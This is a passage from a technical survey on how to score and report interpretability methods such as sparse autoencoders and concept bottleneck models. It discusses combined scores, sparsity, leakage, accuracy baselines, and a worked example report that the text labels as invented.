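If the combined score is the minimum of the separate scores, a high score on one property can't make up for a low score on another. Using the minimum also requires the strong assumption that the scores are on a common scale, so that 0.4 on disentanglement is truly worse than 0.5 on faithfulness. Because the result is just the lowest score, any error in that score carries over in full.

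Average rank uses only the order of the methods on each score, so scales don't matter, which is why Saifullah and colleagues used it. But a lead of 0.001 then counts as much as a lead of 0.3, and the winner can depend on which other methods are compared. Adding a fourth dictionary, D, with scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 makes A win, with an average rank of 2.00 against B's 2.38. D is worse than A on every score, so nobody would choose it, but it pushes B down a place on sparsity and faithfulness.

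The Pareto frontier requires knowing only whether higher or lower is better on each score. It rules out D and leaves the choice between A, B and C open. But it rules out fewer methods as scores are added. If ten methods had unrelated random scores, about three would be on the frontier with two scores, about seven with four, and nearly all ten with eight. Real scores usually agree more than random ones, but in Chanin's audit they ranked similar SAEs almost independently.

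### The case for one number

Anyone who trains fifty SAEs and keeps one, or who lets software tune a setting, needs a single ranking, which a list of separate scores doesn't provide.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of steering language models using a single score, the harmonic mean of an AI judge's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. Wang and colleagues took their steering score from this benchmark. Every steering method has an adjustable strength. Stronger steering always lowered the instruction rating, while the concept rating rose, at least at first. Choosing the strength by the instruction rating alone would result in almost no steering, while using only the concept rating would often ruin the answers. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean.

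The harmonic mean suits this task because all three ratings come from the same judge on the same scale of 0, 1 or 2, and 0 means failure. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept is rated 0, 2 and 2. Its plain mean of 1.33 is higher than that of a mediocre answer rated 1 on all three, but its harmonic mean is 0. *AxBench* also combines the ratings for each answer before averaging over answers. If half the answers lacked the concept, the other half ignored the instruction, and all other ratings were 2, the average ratings would be 1, 1 and 2. Their harmonic mean would be 1.2, even though every answer failed. Combining the ratings for each answer first gives 0. For concept bottleneck models, *Clarity* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy.

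The same severity magnifies the judge's mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that the judge had given a concept rating of 0 to some steered answers that were about the right topic. Such a mistake lowers the combined score of an otherwise perfect answer from 2 to 0, while a plain mean would fall only to 1.33.

Their results also show that the combined score, a harmonic mean, hides which of its components is low. In *AxBench*, SAEs averaged 0.165, far below the 0.894 for asking the model to include the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled latents with the help of forum posts that users had tagged by topic. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a common finetuning method that had scored about 0.6 on the same model. Steering still scored lower than prompting overall, but most of the gap on the concept rating had closed. The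 new labels were therefore largely right, and the remaining shortfall must come mainly from less relevant or less fluent answers.

Publishing the separate scores alongside the combined one takes little extra work. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) gives the harmonic mean and all three ratings, so readers can trace its gains to the concept rating. *AxBench* also plots the concept rating against the instruction rating as steering strength varies. The paper's own method, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, had the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating, so it comes out ahead however a reader weighs the two.

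### The case against one number

Karvonen and colleagues reject a single score for SAEBench. They argue that users have different priorities, that the scores have different scales and amounts of noise, and that any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs.

The objection that weights are arbitrary is weaker when a researcher has to choose between dictionaries. Anyone who picks dictionary B over A has decided that B's gains are worth its losses, and using a formula at least makes that decision explicit. The objection is much stronger for a benchmark, because its designers would be making the decision for people with other purposes. Taking a plain mean doesn't avoid the problem. Four of SAEBench's eight scores measure disentanglement and one measures reconstruction, so a plain mean would give disentanglement half of the total and reconstruction an eighth, only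 because researchers have invented more tests of disentanglement.

Noise is harder to deal with, because researchers often put scores on a common scale by dividing each by its spread across the methods. If the methods are really equal on some score, that spread is pure noise, and the division gives that noise as much influence as a real difference on another score. Chanin's noise thresholds could help set lower weights for noisy scores, but as Chanin points out, an arbitrary function of the latents could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

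### Weights tuned to agree with another benchmark

A researcher can choose the weights that best reproduce scores people already accept, instead of setting them by judgement. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) did this in *CE-Bench* to replace automated interpretability with a cheaper test that needs no AI judge.

Their data are 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, written by GPT-4.1. The two stories in a pair describe opposite versions of the subject, such as a computer of immense power and a device that can't add two numbers. The test runs as follows:

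1. Average each latent's value over the tokens of each story, which gives two lists, V₁ and V₂.
2. Compute |V₁ − V₂| for every latent and take the largest value. This is the contrastive score, C.
3. Compute how far V₁ + V₂ is from its average over all story pairs, and again take the largest value. This is the independence score, I.
4. Combine the two with a sparsity penalty:

CE-Bench score = C + I − 0.25 × S

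The paper calls S "sparsity", but S presumably rises with the number or share of active latents, which would mean the last term penalises dense SAEs.

Gulko and colleagues compared the result with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. They counted how often the two benchmarks put a pair of SAEs in the same order, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Formula | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation |
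|---|---|---|
| C + I | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| C + I − S | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| C + I − 0.25 × S | 77.3% | 0.71 |

The penalty puts 81 more of the 1,128 pairs in the right order, but they chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these same 48 SAEs. They also used these SAEs to compare three ways of summarising the latents, and taking the largest value gave 77.3% agreement, compared with 70.9% for the average. The 77.3% is therefore somewhat optimistic as an estimate for new SAEs. The bias is probably small because they had so few options to choose from, but they can't check this on their other 45 SAEs, which have no SAEBench scores. A better test would set the weight on some SAE designs and measure agreement on the others. The comparison of designs also left out Matryoshka SAEs, the most interesting case.

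The agreement is hard to interpret, which is a bigger problem than its size. Automated interpretability tends to be higher at low L0, so a penalty on active latents improves agreement even if the stories add nothing. The comparison has no row for S alone, so we can't tell how much of the 77.3% comes from the stories. The target is also uncertain, since Chanin could not check automated interpretability against known directions. Tuning can show that a formula is a low-compute substitute for another score on similar SAEs, but not that either one measures interpretability. A formula that closely matched the target would also share its faults.

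The tuning also influences some of the later findings. Gulko and colleagues report that denser SAEs score lower and that wider ones, which had the lowest S, score higher, but both results follow in part from subtracting S. The scale is also unclear. The method rescales C and I, but the paper's example for the computer stories has a contrastive score of 109 and an independence score of 196, and a weight of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing the units. Gulko and colleagues recommend using CE-Bench as a quick filter during development and several metrics for a final evaluation.

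### Sparsity as a score or as a condition

CE-Bench, like any combined score with a sparsity term, rewards sparsity at every level. Someone who must inspect every latent behind an output is better off with 30 than with 300, if the latents are equally good.

More sparsity isn't always better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too low an L0 blends concepts, which damages the explanation itself. Faithfulness and stability don't have this problem to the same degree, because a researcher would rarely object to more of either if the other scores didn't get worse.

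Sparsity also affects the other scores, so a combined score that includes it can count the same thing twice. A very sparse SAE tends to do well on automated interpretability and would then get a bonus for its L0 as well. The effect of sparsity also varies. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to be less interpretable at an L0 of 128 than at 32, but one hierarchical SAE, trained to work at every level up to 128, scored almost the same at both. CE-Bench's penalty would lower that SAE's score at 128 even though it was almost as interpretable there. For steering, Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with an L0 of about 10 had no great advantage over denser ones.

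The alternative is to hold L0 equal and compare the other scores. In the invented example, leaving sparsity out of the plain mean gives A 0.53 and both B and C 0.60, so A drops from first place to last. This is only a rough illustration, because a real comparison would retrain the three dictionaries at the same L0, which would change their other scores too.

Comparing SAEs at a single matched L0 can still mislead. If that L0 is too low, a dictionary that blends concepts can reconstruct better than the correct one, so better reconstruction doesn't show which dictionary is correct. Conclusions can also depend on the L0 chosen. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, interpretability and steering were clearly associated only among the sparsest SAEs. Two designs may work best at different L0 values, and any single level would then favour one of them.

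These problems are a reason to compare designs at several matched levels of sparsity, as Karvonen and colleagues advise, and to report the other scores at each level. A design that scores best at every reasonable L0 is better however much weight a reader gives sparsity. If different designs score best at different levels, the choice depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who can inspect at most 50 latents per input can set an L0 limit of 50 and choose the dictionary within it that does best on the other scores, without giving extra credit for an L0 of 20. Someone who only wants to steer a model may not need a limit.

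## Reporting interpretability scores alongside accuracy

Most papers report accuracy next to their interpretability scores, but researchers use "accuracy" for four different measurements. Only one of them measures faithfulness, and none can replace the scores for sparsity, disentanglement and stability.

### Four measurements called accuracy

| Whose accuracy | How researchers measure it | What it describes |
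|---|---|---|
| The original model's | run the model unchanged | the model, not the explanation |
| The model's after substitution | replace part of the model with the explanation and run it again | the explanation's faithfulness |
| An interpretable model's | train a separate model, such as a concept bottleneck model, and run it | what a user gains or loses by choosing that model |
| A probe's | train a classifier to read a concept from activations or latents | whether the concept can be read there |

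Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts repayment for 85% of applicants. Computing a feature attribution doesn't change the model, so accuracy stays at 85% even if the attribution is wrong. If a researcher replaces one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and accuracy falls to 80%, the five-point drop measures the reconstruction's faithfulness, as loss recovered does. Even if a probe predicts applicants' employment status from the activations with 95% accuracy, the model may not use that information to predict repayment.

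A model can keep the same accuracy after substitution and still behave differently. The original model is wrong about 15% of applicants. If the altered model is wrong about an entirely different 15%, both have an accuracy of 85%, but they disagree about 30% of applicants. Researchers can detect this by also counting the decisions that change.

### Accuracy and stability on tabular data

Reporting stability alongside accuracy is useful only if accurate models can have unstable explanations. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen tested whether this happens, using 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. They split each dataset at random 100 times, trained models on each training set, and ranked the features by importance using 14 methods, including linear model coefficients, tree-based importances, SHAP and integrated gradients. For methods that explain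 single predictions, they summed the results over the training set.

One of their stability scores is average overlap, which compares the top features of two rankings at every depth up to k:

average overlap = (1/k) Σ |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, for d from 1 to k

A_d and B_d are the top d features in the first and second rankings. If one ranking is income, debt, age and the other is debt, income, age, the overlap is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at depths 2 and 3, so the average is 0.67.

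On several datasets, methods with similar accuracy differed widely in stability. Gan and colleagues also fitted a line of stability against accuracy for each dataset. Most lines were flat, and only two had a significant slope. One came from a small genomics dataset on which the neural-network methods scored almost zero on both measures. When Gan and colleagues instead fitted a line for each method across datasets, no slope was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

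These results are evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. One likely reason is that many datasets contain features that carry nearly the same information, so models trained on different splits can rely on different features and still predict equally well. The evidence that accuracy and stability are unrelated is much weaker. Each line has few points, and most methods had similar accuracy on any one dataset, so a moderate association could easily go unnoticed.

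### Accuracy and disentanglement in recommendation models

In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied five models that represent each user's tastes as a short list of numbers. They trained each model with five seeds on four datasets. No public dataset records why people like things, so they derived labels from tags. For example, they labeled a user as having an interest if at least half of the items she had interacted with belonged to the corresponding group of tags. They then computed disentanglement and concept completeness with DCI, the earlier framework that DCI-ES extends.

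For accuracy they used several ranking scores, including NDCG, which is higher when items that the user really chose appear near the top of the recommendations. These are the averages for two of the models, PureSVD, a simple matrix method, and MacridVAE, a neural network designed for disentanglement:

| Dataset | Model | NDCG, top 10 | Disentanglement | Interpretability (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
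| CDs | PureSVD | 0.029 | 0.264 | 0.595 |
| CDs | MacridVAE | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.627 |
| Children's books | PureSVD | 0.230 | 0.122 | 0.438 |
| Children's books | MacridVAE | 0.376 | 0.159 | 0.561 |

The more accurate model was less disentangled on CDs and more disentangled on children's books. Across all models and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and disentanglement was significant in only one of two analyses. The study therefore does not support claims that disentanglement improves or harms recommendations.

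Disentanglement correlated with interpretability, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.95. However, both scores come from the same classifiers, which predict each interest from the user's list of numbers. The interpretability score uses SHAP or LIME to find which entries each classifier relies on, and is high when different classifiers rely on different entries. This is very close to the definition of disentanglement, which makes much of the correlation unsurprising. Nobody tested whether people understood the more disentangled models better.

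Dervishaj and colleagues failed to reproduce published disentanglement scores. For one model on a film dataset, an earlier paper had reported 0.745, but they obtained 0.188. They couldn't get the original code, and the score depends on how researchers build the labels and tune the model. Other researchers can check a disentanglement score only if the paper publishes those choices.

### When concept models are too accurate

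In a concept bottleneck model, high accuracy can be a sign of leakage, where the concept predictions carry information other than the concepts. For example, if the model gives "red bill" a value of 0.62 for one species and 0.64 for another, the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart, even though that difference has nothing to do with the colour of the bill.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this on artificial data in which the concepts contain no information about the correct answer. A model that uses only the concepts should therefore be right about half the time. A model that passed on its concept predictions as decimals was highly accurate, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the predictions were rounded to yes or no.

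Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that even meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions. Suppose an image network's activation has d entries, and a linear classifier with weights w predicts well from them. Replace the concepts with k random mixtures of the entries, and fit a new linear classifier to those. The expected squared difference between the two classifiers' outputs is at most:

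λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the activation in any direction. The bound falls steadily as k grows. Once there are as many random mixtures as entries in the activation, the classifier can recover the whole activation, just as d independent equations determine d unknowns.

To limit leakage, Srivastava and colleagues compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class:

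NEC = (number of non-zero weights from concepts to classes) / (number of classes)

NEC is the average number of concepts used per class, so if three classes use four, five and six concepts, NEC is 5. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 for three bottlenecks. The random bottleneck has untrained concepts. LF-CBM, an earlier method, takes concepts from a language model and scores them with CLIP. VLG-CBM, the paper's own method, uses an object detector to check which concepts are visible. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and ImageNet contains photographs of everyday objects. The ResNets are image networks.

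| Bottleneck | CUB, CLIP | CUB, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4% | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| LF-CBM | 31.4% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

A low NEC doesn't always control leakage, although Srivastava and colleagues conclude that it does. In the CUB results with ResNet-18, random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 percentage points and came within seven of VLG-CBM. With five concepts per class, the classifier still has about 1,000 weights for 200 species, and each species can use a different five of the 512 random mixtures. Accuracy at a fixed NEC is therefore informative only when compared with a random bottleneck's accuracy at the same NEC.

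NEC also helps make short explanations faithful. Researchers often show a user only the five most important concepts, even if the model uses many more. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of LF-CBM's decisions on CUB changed, compared with 0.12% of VLG-CBM's. The small change for VLG-CBM is expected, because they had already restricted it to about five concepts per class.

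Leakage can also enter through the training labels. VLG-CBM's detector looks only for concepts that a language model has listed for the image's class, so the label "spotted breast" also reveals something about the species. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out this problem and take their concepts from an SAE instead. They use GPT-4.1 to name each latent and label up to about 1,000 images for it, then train a new bottleneck on those labels, because a latent's name is only a guess about what it detects. They also extend NEC to count the concepts that contribute to a decision, and report higher accuracy than earlier concept models at the same sparsity.

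Researchers now commonly compare these models by their accuracy at a few fixed NEC values. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses values such as 5, 10 and 20, and estimates the accuracy at each by interpolating between trained models with nearby NEC values.

Researchers can also measure leakage directly, but a model can get a good leakage score trivially. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and another design, ECBM, scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information. The scores come from a single training run.

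### Clarity

A model can also be accurate with few concepts that aren't in the image at all. Panousis and Marcos designed *Clarity* to detect this. Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts that are inactive on an image, precision (P) is the share of active concepts that human labellers also marked as present, and accuracy (A) is the share of images classified correctly. The score is their harmonic mean:

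Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP)

They tested it on CUB, which has labels for 312 attributes of birds, and SUN, which has labels for 102 attributes of scenes. Some models took their concept scores from CLIP, without any attribute labels, and others used a predictor trained on the labels. Each model also learned which concepts to switch on for each image, either with a penalty on their number (ℓ0) or with a learned probability for each concept (Bernoulli). These are results with the larger of two CLIP versions:

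| Dataset | Concept scores | Selection | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CLIP | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| CUB | CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| CUB | trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| SUN | CLIP | ℓ0 | 65.1% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| SUN | CLIP | Bernoulli | 62.0% | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| SUN | trained predictor | Bernoulli | 56.4% | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

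On CUB, the two Bernoulli models are about equally accurate and equally sparse, but one is three times as precise. Someone who saw only accuracy and sparsity would have no reason to prefer the more precise one. On SUN, the more precise model is 5.6 points less accurate, so a user has to choose between precision and accuracy.

The CLIP models' low precision is even worse than it looks. The paper's two example birds have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.09. The trained predictor did better partly because it had attribute labels, which the CLIP models lacked.

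Clarity hardly changes with sparsity once most concepts are inactive. For the best CUB model, cutting the active concepts from 31 to 3 would raise sparsity from 0.90 to 0.99, but Clarity only from 0.70 to 0.72 if nothing else changed. A plain count of active concepts would better show readers how much shorter the list has become.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people 30 images each, together with the active concepts and their contributions. The participants rated how likely the model was to have classified each image correctly, from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). Each model's average rating, which Panousis and Marcos call trust, correlated with Clarity at 0.97, precision at 0.94, sparsity at 0.63 and accuracy at −0.47.

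The p-values imply that these correlations cover only eight models, too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. A version of Clarity without sparsity did equally well. People trusted models with precise concepts, but the average rating doesn't show whether they could tell a correct classification from a wrong one. The negative correlation between trust and accuracy isn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that trust rose with accuracy.

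### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On carefully prepared data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or medical measurements, simple models often do as well as complex ones.

Yang and colleagues' results with locally sparse networks support her on data of this kind. They compared 13 methods on six datasets with between 2,000 and 5,748 columns and at most 721 training samples. A version of their network that makes a linear prediction from a few columns chosen for each sample had the best median rank. On one dataset with 136 training samples, it used a median of 6 columns and was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 62.6% for an ordinary network using all the columns. With so few samples,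 a network that can use thousands of columns easily fits noise, so sparsity improves accuracy.

Images and text are harder cases. De Santis and colleagues note that concept bottleneck models often perform much worse than ordinary networks when researchers control for leakage. For language models, the clearest measurements of the loss in performance come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

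They plotted capability against circuit size. Capability is the model's loss in predicting ordinary Python code, so it corresponds to the accuracy of an interpretable model. Circuit size is the number of edges in a circuit, averaged over 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15 when they replaced the activation of every node outside the circuit with its average.

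At equal capability, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than an ordinary model's. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, so the trade-off between capability and circuit size can shift. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

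They call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, so they also examined three circuits by hand. In one, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. This happened in the full sparse model, and also in ordinary models of similar capability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count. But they chose these circuits for their apparent simplicity, and circuits for harder tasks still contained nodes with several functions. Wu, Tonin and Cevher later found that sparse weights made the circuits for different tasks overlap more, which is another reason for caution.

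This doesn't refute Rudin, because a gap between one interpretable model and one ordinary model doesn't rule out a better interpretable model. But it means researchers have to measure the gap for each kind of data and include compute in the comparison.

### Why baselines belong in the table

A probe's accuracy can look impressive until someone compares it with a simpler method's. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on SAE latents with standard classifiers, such as logistic regression, trained on the raw activations. They used 113 datasets and focused on conditions where SAEs might help, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods didn't consistently improve results over the standard classifiers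 alone.

The choice of baseline can decide the conclusion. In SAEBench, every SAE beat a classifier that reads one entry of the raw activation. This shows that a latent detects a concept better than a raw entry does, but it doesn't show that an SAE is the best detector. Someone who has labels and wants a detector should compare the SAE with a probe that uses the whole activation. An SAE may still help someone without labels find out which concepts to look for, but a probe's accuracy doesn't measure that.

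### An early example

In 2021, Yang and colleagues reported accuracy alongside several interpretability scores in one table. They treated each image of a handwritten digit as a row of 784 numbers and tuned each method to select about ten pixels per image. They measured stability with a local Lipschitz score, and faithfulness as the correlation between a pixel's importance and the effect of removing it.

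| Method | Accuracy | Pixels used | Stability (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with SHAP | 96.8% | 8 | 0.418 | 0.531 |
| REAL-x | 97.0% | 10 | 0.415 | 0.885 |
| TabNet | 96.8% | 6 | 0.265 | 0.759 |
| Locally sparse network | 98.5% | 7 | 0.256 | 0.987 |
| The same with a stability penalty | 98.3% | 6 | 0.065 | 0.917 |

The last two rows show that the penalty on differences between similar images cuts the Lipschitz score to a quarter and lowers accuracy by 0.16 points. Yang and colleagues say that other qualities don't suffer much, but the table includes faithfulness, so readers can see that it falls by 0.07.

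TabNet is about as accurate as REAL-x and the random forest, but it selects several blank pixels. Yang and colleagues suspect that it encodes its prediction in which pixels it selects, which would be much like leakage in a concept model.

The table doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs, and it has no row for randomly chosen pixels. Its stability column also doesn't compare methods fairly, because doubling every number in an attribution doubles its Lipschitz score without changing what a reader can learn from it.

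### A sample report

In this invented example, a researcher compares two SAE designs on one layer of a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. She trains each dictionary five times, and the ± values are 95% intervals over those runs. The random dictionary has frozen random directions. For the supervised row, she uses labelled data to find the directions for RAVEL, and a linear probe on the whole activation for the last column.

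| Explanation | L0 | Model's accuracy | Answers changed | RAVEL | Dictionary match (PW-MCC) | Probe's accuracy, 1 latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 90.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Design A | 50 | 84.1 ± 0.6% | 9% | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 76 ± 1% |
| Design A | 100 | 86.9 ± 0.5% | 6% | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 77 ± 1% |
| Design A | 200 | 88.3 ± 0.4% | 4% | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 76 ± 1% |
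| Design B | 50 | 83.0 ± 0.7% | 10% | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 78 ± 1% |
| Design B | 100 | 86.1 ± 0.5% | 7% | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 79 ± 1% |
| Design B | 200 | 88.1 ± 0.4% | 4% | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 78 ± 1% |
| Random dictionary | 100 | 71.5 ± 1.5% | 24% | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 70 ± 2% |
| Supervised baseline | – | – | – | 0.87 ± 0.01 | – | 91 ± 1% (all entries) |

The L0 column lets readers separate the effects of sparsity from those of design. If the researcher had trained only design A at an L0 of 200 and design B at 50, A would seem to preserve the model's accuracy better by 5.3 points. At equal L0, its lead is at most 1.1 points. Testing three L0 levels also shows that B's advantage on RAVEL is clear at 50 and 100 but not at 200.

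She needs several seeds because a single run could have scored well by chance, and because the dictionary match can't be computed from one run. Five runs give ten pairs of dictionaries, but the pairs aren't independent because they share runs. She therefore calculates the interval for the match by leaving out one run at a time.

Readers can use the intervals to judge which differences deserve attention. If two RAVEL scores each have an interval of ±0.03, the interval for their difference is about ±0.04. B's lead of 0.06 at an L0 of 100 is larger than that margin, but its lead of 0.02 at an L0 of 200 is smaller.

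The random and supervised rows provide reference points for the scores. At an L0 of 100, A scores 0.66 on RAVEL, which is 38% of the way from the random dictionary to the supervised method, and B scores 0.72, which is 56% of the way. Without those rows, both would look like good scores. The probe column shows that both designs are poor choices for someone who only wants to detect a labelled concept.

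The original model's row gives the accuracy before substitution, which readers need to judge whether 86.9% represents a small or a large loss. The column for changed answers shows differences that the accuracy figure misses. At an L0 of 100, design A lowers accuracy by 3.1 points but changes 6% of the answers. Nearly half of those changes don't show up in the accuracy figure, because some wrong answers became right and others were replaced by different wrong answers.
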